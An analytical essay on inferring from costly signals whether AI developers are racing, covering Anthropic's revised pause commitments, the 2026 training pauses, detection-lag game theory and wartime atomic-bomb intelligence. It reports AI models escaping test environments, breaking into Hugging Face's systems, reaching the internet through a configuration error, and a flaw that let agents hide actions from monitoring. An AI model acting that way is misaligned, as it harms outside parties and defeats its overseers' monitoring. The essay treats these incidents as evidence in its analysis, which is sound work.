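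One act can carry information in more than one way. A government that mobilises its army spends money it can't recover and makes backing down more embarrassing. When an AI company announces that outside inspectors will have permanent desks in its offices, it takes on a continuing expense and makes a promise the public can hold it to.

### When a cost separates racers from others

An expensive signal is not necessarily an informative one. For the signal to separate the two types of actor, an actor that is not racing must gain by sending it and a racing actor must lose. If being believed is worth $B$, and the signal costs a non-racer $c_N$ and a racer $c_R$, the condition is

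$$c_N < B < c_R$$

Suppose a laboratory is considering a six-month pause. Being believed not to be racing is worth 10 to it, because regulators would relax and competitors might slow down. A non-racer that paused would lose 4 in sales. A racer would lose those sales and also its position, which it cares about much more, for a total loss of 15. A non-racer would therefore pause, for a net gain of 6, while a racer would not, because it would lose a net 5. Anyone who sees the pause can conclude that the laboratory is not racing.

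Now suppose the racer would lose only 8 by pausing. It comes out 2 ahead, so it pauses as well, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Pausing still means a large loss, twice as large for a racer as for a non-racer, but observers can't use it to tell the two apart.

Outsiders rarely know these costs. If an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that a racer's cost is 15 and a 30% chance that it is 8, the observer should expect 30% of racers to pause, along with every non-racer. A pause then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, so an observer who started with a 50% probability of racing should lower it to about 23% after seeing one.

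Giving up time or position is usually better evidence that a developer or state isn't racing than spending money is. A testing centre costs about the same whoever builds it, but losing six months hurts a racer more because it has a stronger desire to be first. However, a racer gives up little by pausing if its competitors are years behind, if it is waiting for chips anyway, or if it stops selling a model while it continues to train the next one.

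University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page account of the abilities and risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview. It withheld the model from the public because it was so good at cyberattacks, and gave access to selected partners. Anthropic presumably lost some sales, so the decision is reasonable evidence of caution about release. But it is poor evidence about the pace of development, because a racer could also have withheld the model and used it internally to build its successor.

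Observers can also misjudge how much a signal's cost matters to its sender. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional. A company funded by investors may worry little about a year of lost revenue that would alarm a finance ministry.

### An early comparison of companies

*Decoding Intentions* contains one of the first attempts to read AI companies' conduct in this way. Its example dates from just after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a release that the brief says appeared to spur "frantic corner-cutting" elsewhere. Anthropic held back its first Claude model until another company had put out a product of similar ability. The brief classes this delay as an installment cost and takes it to show that Anthropic was willing to avoid adding to the rush.

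Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had little obvious reason to flatter its competitor. The inference from Anthropic's delay also holds up fairly well, because Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, which is what a racer wants most. It is less clear how much a racer in Anthropic's position would have lost by delaying, since a small company might have struggled to serve millions of users anyway.

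Like other judgments about intent, the comparison has become outdated. Anthropic's delay was evidence about its leaders when the company and its market were much smaller and they had not yet had to decide what to do with a lead.

### Greater power and changed intentions

Patell and Guest describe two reasons why even a convincing signal may not stay convincing. They ask how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They explicitly leave aside restraint in building AI, so the United States could develop it at full speed and still be restrained in their sense.

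The *power-shift problem* is that an actor may behave well only while it is weak, much like the problem Yoder describes with rising powers. Sums that look enormous today might also be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer, so the threat of losing them would no longer restrain it.

The *type-shift problem* is that an actor's intentions can change after it signals them, because new leaders take over and existing ones change their minds. Standard signalling models leave this out by giving each actor a fixed type, such as aggressive or restrained. Patell and Guest add that rivals may expect power itself to make a government more aggressive. Suppose a perfect signal shows that a company is not racing today, but an observer sees a 20% chance each year that it will start, and no chance that it will then stop. The probability that it is still not racing after two years is 0.8 × 0.8, or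 64%.

These problems affect Quek's four kinds of signal differently. Tying hands works only if someone would punish a broken promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. Foreign governments could do little to punish a state that no longer needed them.

Sunk costs and installment costs work less well, because the aggressive state has more to gain from being believed. If it avoids a preventive attack, it gets peace now and dominance later. When a signal costs both states the same, there is no cost at which only the restrained state would send it. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to a restrained state and 30 to an aggressive one. At a cost of 5, both send the signal. At 20, only the aggressive state does, so an observer who found the signal reassuring would be wrong. At 40, neither does.

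Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising. For instance, the United States might place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word, but the assets would have to be worth more than whatever it gained by breaking it. They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make the feared act impossible. A country might build AI systems that cannot help attack other countries, or that always refuse to. Rivals would then need to verify that the known systems worked as claimed and that there were no secret ones, and both are very hard.

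They still conclude that a rival may need only a little reassurance to decide against war if it is unsure whether such power is possible or whether America would abuse it. Several weak measures together might provide that reassurance. Similarly, evidence about whether a competitor is racing only has to shift the probability enough to change a decision, which may take much less than proof.

The argument against sunk costs applies less well to building AI than to using it. A state that spends money on reassurance keeps its lead in AI and can still exploit it later. A developer that stops training gives up some of its lead, and with it some of the power that people fear it will abuse, so a pause in development is more informative than an equally expensive gesture. The power-shift problem returns, though, when a company promises to pause at some future level of ability, because it would have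 to keep the promise when it had the most to gain from breaking it.

Audiences may also attribute a signal to the wrong sender. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Such readers might take a company's promise to slow down as a promise by the US government, even though the company has no authority to make one on its behalf.

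### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has had a published, voluntary policy on catastrophic risk since September 2023. Early versions committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it fell behind on safety. This was a clear case of tying hands, because breaking the commitment would put the company's reputation at risk.

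Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, made pausing depend on competitors. An appendix covers what Anthropic would do if it had, or was about to have, a "highly capable" model and had clear evidence that no competitor would have one soon. A highly capable model is roughly one that could fit two years of recent AI progress into one year. In that situation, Anthropic would require a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, and would "delay AI development and deployment as needed" to get one. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

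If every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic also promises to match or exceed those competitors' safety standards, again delaying if necessary. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could easily copy, the company promises a significant effort to match it but does not commit to delaying. Nowhere in the appendix does Anthropic promise to delay in the case that worries people most, where a careless competitor is close behind.

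Anthropic's main reason is the collective action problem that Fudenberg and Koh also describe. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that PC Gamer repeated in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

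In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) added three practical difficulties. The company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial left the real risk unclear. The political climate had also turned against regulation. And one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards the old policy implied for later models, such as protecting them from theft by the most capable states.

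Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he did not expect such a policy to make any frontier company pause alone for long, and that some firms near the frontier would see a rival's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning".

The old promise was weaker than it looked because it had an escape clause from the start, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, it could do so whenever another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, the main change is that Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead. Previously,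 it started with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were lax.

An outsider who compared what Anthropic told different audiences might have noticed the weakness earlier. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The escape clause was in a footnote. Karnofsky agreed that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Other critics argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes.

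That goes slightly too far, because Anthropic did lose trust. But the loss was too small to hold the company to its promise once its leaders thought the promise unwise. Observers should remember this when other developers make pledges that they alone can revise.

The new wording is more informative about racing than most corporate statements. Anthropic in effect admits that it may accept more risk when rivals are close, which is half of what racing means. The admission damages its reputation for caution, and the company has repeated it in a formal policy, a public announcement and an interview. But the admission is also convenient, because a company that would go just as fast without competitors might want to blame them for its speed.

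The definition of racing also requires a wish to be first. Anthropic's stated aim is to stay close enough to the frontier to do safety research and influence others, which might require only keeping up. Its promise to match careful competitors also resembles pacing. The wording fits both a company that is racing and one that would gladly pace if everyone else did, and the two are hard to tell apart while any competitor remains careless.

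If Anthropic one day delayed a model because it was far ahead, it could still have been racing before then. A racer with a comfortable lead has little to lose by waiting. If being believed were worth 10 to it and a pause set it back 3 instead of 15, it would gain 7 by pausing and being believed. A racer would also be expected to ease off once rivals fell behind, so such a delay would suggest that rivalry had driven the earlier speed, though a company that had wanted to go more slowly all along might do the same.

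Anthropic has since softened the wording. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified in its revision log that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. By July, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. A promise to consider something is almost impossible to break, so this one does not constrain the company. The pauses that AI companies made in 2026 are better evidence.

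Dropping its firm promise to pause may have made Anthropic's assessments of its own models more reliable as evidence. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced the company to stop. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable judgements. An outsider who saw no pause could not tell whether the danger was absent or Anthropic had been reluctant to find it.

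The new policy requires a public report on risk every three to six months. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by the risks other developers already create, it must explain how its abilities and safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its assessment. Its board and an independent trust must both approve that report. Williams and Freund caution that the company still largely assesses itself and decides what to leave out. Even so, a published admission that competitors influenced a particular decision would be stronger evidence of racing than any general statement about competition, because few companies would make one if it were untrue.

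## What the AI companies' pauses of 2026 reveal

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their AI development twice in the second half of 2026 while continuing other work. Three of the four pauses followed incidents in which AI models reached computer systems or networks that should have been closed to them.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and products |
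| Anthropic, summer | Cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models; higher-risk reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Evaluations and most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next flagship model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

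Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks.

### The summer pauses

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume, according to its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. The post also announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which was apparently already over. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out that other research and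 work on customer products had continued.

These details suggest that OpenAI was mainly responding to the incident. The pause came straight after it, fell hardest on work that could cause another one, and ended in stages as the company secured each kind of work. A racing company might well have done the same, because models that attack outsiders can lead to lawsuits and a company that loses control of its models is unlikely to win the race. Suppose 90% of non-racing companies and 70% of racing ones would pause after such an incident. Someone who had put the chance that OpenAI was racing at 50% would then lower it only to about 44% because of the pause.

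The longer hold on the largest run is somewhat better evidence of restraint. OpenAI said it wanted more evidence that its models behave as intended (alignment) before going ahead, so repairing the test environment was not enough. It also took on the continuing expense of new monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. But it restarted the run ten days after the announcement, and by 1 September it was planning to release its next model, Astra, "soon" (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

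OpenAI had delayed Astra in early August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyberattack ability in its safety policy. Like Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public, this delay is little evidence of the pace of development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that delaying a release may not even shrink the developer's lead much. Followers learn from the models that leaders release, so if American laboratories held theirs back for six months, Chinese laboratories would have about six months' less progress to learn from. A leading developer that is racing could therefore delay a release and lose revenue but keep most of its lead.

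Like OpenAI, Anthropic stopped some work, but outsiders at first thought that it had not paused. On 14 August the company said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as diverging. On 31 August Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped some work after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The two statements are compatible, because stopping some training tasks is much less than halting a model's development, but the earlier one was not a full account of Anthropic's conduct.

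Anthropic's halt to cybersecurity evaluations is poor evidence of slower development, since a company can train models without them and may even save time by skipping them. The pause in higher-risk reinforcement learning is more relevant. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own, so Anthropic slowed down partly in response to a rival. But the disclosure was news about a danger, which would have mattered even to a company that didn't care who was ahead.

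In the same post Anthropic described an earlier stop. By spring it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning, faster than it could check them. In April it began a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments it was using, and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. These steps came before the summer's incidents and the public calls for pacing that followed, so neither can explain them. However, even a racing company had good reason to fix its training tasks and improve its security, because broken tasks produce worse models and a stolen model could reach a competitor.

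### Governments, employees and investors

Political pressure is another possible explanation, though there is little direct evidence for it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. Both companies were also dealing with a voluntary federal review, so officials may have encouraged caution without ordering it.

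In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* recounts. Anthropic had no choice, so its compliance reveals nothing about its restraint.

Antitrust law may also discourage joint pauses. Competitors that agree to slow down risk being accused of running a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Companies might therefore be more willing to slow down together than their separate, partial pauses suggest.

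Employees had been pressing for more caution since July, when 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, and said each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave without a pause. A racing company needs its researchers, so it might pause for two weeks to keep them.

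Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in August. A pause could reassure investors who feared another incident, but it could also delay the products investors were counting on. The share sales therefore don't clearly support either reading of the summer pauses.

### Amodei's appeal and the second round of pauses

Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he agreed with Amodei, and Elon Musk expressed support. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips for training AI, did not think the industry needed to slow down.

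How much these replies reveal depends on the situation the companies are in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had compared that situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does. In that case the endorsements reveal little about what the companies will do. Fudenberg and Koh consider a more hopeful case in *Racing to Ruin*, in which disaster is likely enough that each firm would rather stop if its rival did. Executives in that position have a reason to say they would stop, since each needs the others to know it. But a company that intended to continue would also want its rivals to stop and might give the same reply, so even here the replies are only weak evidence.

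Later that month one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found before resuming training. Like the summer pause, this one followed an incident and ended once OpenAI had strengthened its defences. It affected more of the company's frontier training, but it is only slightly better evidence of restraint, because a second escape in three months would also have alarmed a company that was racing.

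Anthropic's delay in November is more informative. On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that the company had put off pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on security. "This delay was not caused by any safety incidents," he wrote, as quoted in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following them.

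The usual explanations for a pause are weaker here. Anthropic says that no incident forced it to stop, and it gave up time at the most expensive stage of development while OpenAI remained free to continue. If 30% of non-racing companies and 10% of racing ones would pause under these conditions, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Anthropic was racing should lower that estimate to 25%.

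There are still reasons for caution. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei said would make up for some of the lost time. Outsiders who had not seen Anthropic's original schedule could not rule out that the model was running late anyway. The delay also strengthened Amodei's campaign for federal legislation, which would bind his competitors. Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking rules that protect it from competition.

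The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic financially either. It had raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut eleven days earlier, and its shares rose 16% on the day of the essay. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese version of the same article, notes that a broker had issued a favourable first rating that day and that the company had joined an MSCI share index, so the delay may not explain the rise. It also cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, who thinks slower development suits the laboratories because each new model costs far more than the last and investors can more easily see a route to profit if spending slows. If he is right, a racing company would lose less by pausing than it appears to, so the likelihood ratio is closer to 1.

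OpenAI's leaders responded within hours but did not offer a matching delay. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far an AI system's intelligence may exceed that of humans. Companies could raise the limit as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring intelligence by how accurately a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes results hard to compare. According to UA.News, OpenAI's leaders did not say what should happen to a company that broke the limit.

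### Detection lag

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October. For those three weeks, a competitor relying on public statements would have thought OpenAI was still paused. Anthropic's summer pause created the opposite problem, because rivals did not know it had stopped some of its training.

*Racing to Ruin* includes a version of the race in which a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. The news arrives at a constant rate $\omega$, so the mean delay is $1/\omega$. Once it arrives, the firm knows that its rival has stopped, but not when. Until then, the firm cannot tell whether its rival is still developing or has stopped without the news having reached it yet.

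Suppose a firm gives a probability of $q$ that its rival has just stopped, and then hears nothing for a time $T$. The probability that the rival has stopped becomes

$$\frac{q\,e^{-\omega T}}{q\,e^{-\omega T}+1-q}$$

If $q$ is 50% and the mean lag is six months, a rival that has stopped has a 37% chance of producing no news of it for six months, while one that has not stopped is certain to produce none. Six months without news therefore lowers the probability that the rival has stopped from 50% to 0.37/1.37, or about 27%, and a full year lowers it to about 12%. With a mean lag of only two months, six months without news would lower it to about 5%.

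The lag puts the firm that stops first at a disadvantage. Until its rival finds out, that firm makes no progress, loses profit to the rival, and remains exposed to the disaster that the rival might cause. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms learn of each other's stops too slowly, both may race forever, even though each knows that the other is rational. If they learn fast enough, both eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still rather stop second, so they may go past the upper bound that holds when each firm sees the other stop immediately. The expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as the lag does.

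In the model, stopping is permanent, whereas the pauses of 2026 were temporary. A real competitor has to find out about a pause and then keep checking that it hasn't ended.

### How much trust a joint stop requires

Even prompt news may not be enough if a firm suspects its rival will never stop. To illustrate how much trust the firm then needs, Fudenberg and Koh use a discount rate $r$ of 0.1 and a constant disaster rate of 1. A firm's profit grows at a rate $\alpha$ of 0.5 from its own progress and shrinks at a rate $\beta$ of 0.25 from its rival's. With time measured in years, there is a 63% chance of disaster within a year if development continues. At a detection rate of 0.5, the mean detection lag is two years, and the paper's formulas give the following values, measured in years of the firm's current profit.

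| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop at once | 10 |
| The rival stops, and the firm continues until it has confirmation | 5.45 |
| The firm stops first, and a willing rival stops when it finds out | 3.24 |
| Both firms continue forever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops, and the rival never does | 0.74 |

Let $p$ be the probability, in the firm's view, that its rival is willing to stop. Suppose that willing firms are expected to stop on a particular date. The firm can stop as well, or it can continue until it has confirmation that the rival has stopped. It prefers to stop if

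$$10p+0.74(1-p)\;\geq\;5.45p+1.18(1-p)$$

This holds when $p$, the chance each firm gives the other of being willing to stop, is at least 8.7%. Below that, racing forever is the only equilibrium.

A firm needs more trust to stop first. If its rival will not move until it has news, the firm compares $3.24p+0.74(1-p)$ with the 1.18 it gets when both continue forever, and prefers to stop only if $p$ exceeds about 17%. When $p$ is between 9% and 17%, the firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 17%, racing forever becomes unlikely. At 50%, the probability that two willing firms never stop is at most about 4% in any equilibrium.

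These thresholds are low because continuing is so dangerous in the example. With a disaster rate of 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas make racing the only equilibrium below about 38%. Companies that think AI is less dangerous therefore need more trust in each other before they will stop. The example's values violate one of the paper's conditions, that $r$ exceed $\alpha-\beta$, but the payoffs in the table remain finite because the disaster rate is high.

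A firm that is racing may still be willing to stop if its rival does, and a firm that would never stop may not be racing, because it would carry on even without a rival. A company deciding whether to pause therefore needs to know whether its rival would pause too, more than whether that rival has been racing so far.

A fairly weak signal could be enough to make a joint stop possible. Suppose that before Anthropic delayed its flagship model in November, OpenAI saw only a 5% chance that Anthropic was willing to stop. Suppose also that OpenAI considered a willing company three times as likely as an unwilling one to make such a delay. The delay would raise OpenAI's estimate to about 14%. If Anthropic saw the same chance that OpenAI was willing, a joint stop would become possible in the example, though neither company would yet be willing to go first.

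### When faster detection makes stopping harder

In this model, speeding up detection can first prevent the firms from stopping together and only later give one of them a reason to stop first. When the firms are supposed to stop on the same date, each is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Faster detection strengthens that temptation, because the firm runs the risk of disaster for less time while it waits. But it also helps a firm that stops first, since a willing rival will follow sooner.

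Suppose two firms each give the other about an 8% chance of being willing to stop. If the mean monitoring lag is longer than about 2.3 years, they can stop together. If it is between about seven months and 2.3 years, both race forever, because waiting for confirmation is too attractive and stopping first is still too risky. If it is below about seven months, stopping first is worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore leave two distrustful firms worse off than either poor or very good monitoring would.

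*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an older model that gives a different reason for concern about transparency. In the model, each team decides once how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the danger can increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is only just behind has reason to cut safety slightly to get ahead, and the leader, knowing this, has reason to cut safety too. If neither knew the other's position, both might be more careful.

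This is consistent with the finding that very fast detection helps firms to stop, because the two models concern different information. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has stopped. A company could in principle prove that it had halted a training run without revealing how capable its AI systems were.

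### Capabilities kept inside the company

Public information about a pause is least useful when a company's best systems are private. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag during which a firm's new capabilities remain hidden from its rival, and this makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose the lag is six months and two firms have settled on half of top speed. If one secretly returned to full speed, it would gain three months' worth of full-speed progress on its rival before the rival noticed.

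In that version of the model, hidden capabilities create neither profit nor risk until the firm deploys them. The assumption about risk looks too optimistic after 2026, when models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. The assumption about profit leaves out one of the main attractions of a private model, that the firm can use it to build the next one.

Under Amodei's November proposals, a company could not use a model for research that makes AI more capable in the first 14 days after training it. The company would also face an initial waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before it could use a much stronger model to improve later ones, with limited exceptions for safety work. These rules would reduce what a racer gains by withholding a model from the public while using it internally, but only if somebody could check that companies obeyed them.

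For that, Amodei proposes independent evaluators with the same access as employees. They could confirm that a training run had stopped without publishing the model's capabilities. This would shorten the detection lag while still withholding the information that worried Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Early experience suggests even insiders would struggle to see everything. In a pilot review at OpenAI, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October, The Straits Times reported.

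## What silence and missing evidence reveal

Much of what a rival does never becomes public, so an observer also has to interpret missing evidence. Researchers in a field may stop publishing, or a search for a secret data centre may find nothing. People have taken such gaps both as a sign that a rival is hiding a programme and as a sign that it has none.

### Flerov's letter

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by anything. After the German invasion he served as an air force lieutenant but tried to keep up with research on uranium. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing articles on the subject, which had appeared regularly before the war. He concluded that the work had become secret and that other countries were building an atomic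 bomb.

Flerov wrote to several scientists and officials, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning that once the West had a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. It is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter.

Flerov was right that a secret project existed. Fission was among the most exciting subjects in physics, so the sudden end to publications on it was very good evidence that somebody was withholding them. It was much weaker evidence of a bomb programme, because scientists can keep secrets for other reasons.

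Papers on fission disappeared before the United States had a large programme to hide. The historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that scientists in Britain, France and Germany began withholding their fission work after war broke out in September 1939. American journals kept publishing such work for most of another year. The Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard, who feared a German bomb, persuaded a few colleagues to hold back particular papers, but the government's uranium committee did almost nothing. When Szilard raised secrecy in April 1940, the only response was an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves.

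In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired, which published the harmless ones and withheld the rest. The censorship was complete within weeks, and physicists ran it without government participation. A Soviet reader who noticed the gap at the end of 1940 would have had much the same evidence as Flerov, but would have been wrong to infer a large American bomb programme from it.

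To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that the Americans have a large programme, and that such a programme would make the papers disappear 95% of the time. If the reader assumes that papers would otherwise disappear only 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 19 and the probability of a programme rises to 95%. If the reader puts the chance of silence without a programme at 50%, because worried physicists might censor themselves, the ratio is only 1.9 and the probability rises to about 66%.

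Silence can also mean that research has stopped. Soviet nuclear research ended in 1941 because most physicists had moved to other war work, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. An American who noticed that winter that Soviet papers on fission were no longer appearing, and who reasoned as Flerov did, would have inferred a secret project when none existed.

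Leo Szilard misread apparent secrecy in 1939, when he learned of a telegram describing Frédéric Joliot's experiments in Paris as secret and assumed that Joliot was working on fission. Joliot was indeed about to do so, but the telegram wasn't evidence of it. Weart shows that it came from a misunderstanding of some kind, since Joliot had not begun his fission experiments when its recipient left Paris.

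Szilard wrote to Joliot that he might send a cable within a few weeks if physicists in New York agreed to keep their results secret. When no cable came, Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and published their finding that fission releases neutrons. But Szilard had been waiting for results and arguing with his colleagues, and was about to cable when he heard that the French had published. Joliot's group had overestimated how quickly he would send a message if he were still pursuing the plan.

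Shortly after the German invasion of June 1941, and some months before Flerov wrote to Stalin, Soviet intelligence reported major British and American efforts to build a fission weapon, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. In September 1942 the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume its uranium research and report on whether a bomb was possible. An editorial note to a letter by Kurchatov, the physicist who led the project, says that both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports had prodded Stalin into starting the programme, which was still small.

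Flerov may have helped, then, but the missing papers mattered mainly because they matched the spies' reports. A forger who wanted to frighten Moscow with false reports of a bomb could not easily have kept such papers out of the American journals as well. The story that Flerov deduced the American bomb from the missing papers alone, and so started the Soviet one, exaggerates their importance.

### The British and American readings of Germany

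British scientists knew that German physicists understood fission, but they wanted to find out whether Germany had a bomb project large enough that it might succeed.

A popular account has Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist working in Britain, going through the lecture lists that German universities published, to see whether physicists were still teaching at their usual posts. Good confirmation of this is hard to find, so it is best treated as a plausible story. Something close to it did happen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994), a personal essay by the federation's president, Jeremy Stone, describes Peierls and his colleague Klaus Fuchs assessing literature on German progress. By February 1942 they had concluded that German sources gave no "very new indications on work of interest". (Fuchs was later exposed as a Soviet spy.)

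A lack of new results in German publications would, on its own, have been poor evidence that Germany was doing little. German scientists had been withholding papers on fission since 1939, so the journals would have carried little on the subject whether or not a large programme existed. Flerov had taken a similar silence in journals as a sign that a programme did exist.

Lecture lists would have been better evidence, because a professor's absence is harder to hide than a research result. A programme big enough to produce a bomb within a few years would have needed a large share of Germany's physicists, and their departure would have left gaps in the teaching. To hide those gaps, the authorities would have had to print false timetables for courses that students expected to attend.

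But full lecture lists could only have been evidence against a large programme, and anyone who inferred from them that Germany had no fission project would have been wrong. Germany had a smaller one. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* describes how the army physicist Kurt Diebner took charge of a fission project in September 1939 and used the draft to recruit leading physicists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg.

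According to a history that Stone quotes, Germany had made the decisions that ruled out a bomb by the summer of 1942, and the British were convinced of this by the summer of 1943. Fuchs and Peierls reported in February 1942, when the matter may still have been open in Berlin. However well they read the literature, they could not have learned from it what German officials would decide a few months later.

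In 1943 Michael Perrin, British intelligence's chief scientific adviser on nuclear matters, gave the British view to General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project. Groves replied, "Well, you may be right, but I don't believe you."

Groves had good reason to be cautious, because Germany had excellent physicists and a powerful industry, and wrongly dismissing a German bomb would have had terrible consequences. The essay quotes him as holding that "unless and until we had positive knowledge to the contrary", the Americans had to assume that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with full government support. This was a sensible rule for deciding what to prepare for, but much less sensible for deciding what to believe, because failing to find a German programme, however thorough the search, could never have changed Groves's mind.

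Stone gives a less flattering explanation: the American military also wanted the bomb for its own sake and had no interest in announcing that the German threat had gone. He is openly making a moral case against some of the people involved, which is a reason to read his essay with caution. But the two explanations are compatible, because an official who already has a reason to continue will find it easy to demand more proof that he should stop.

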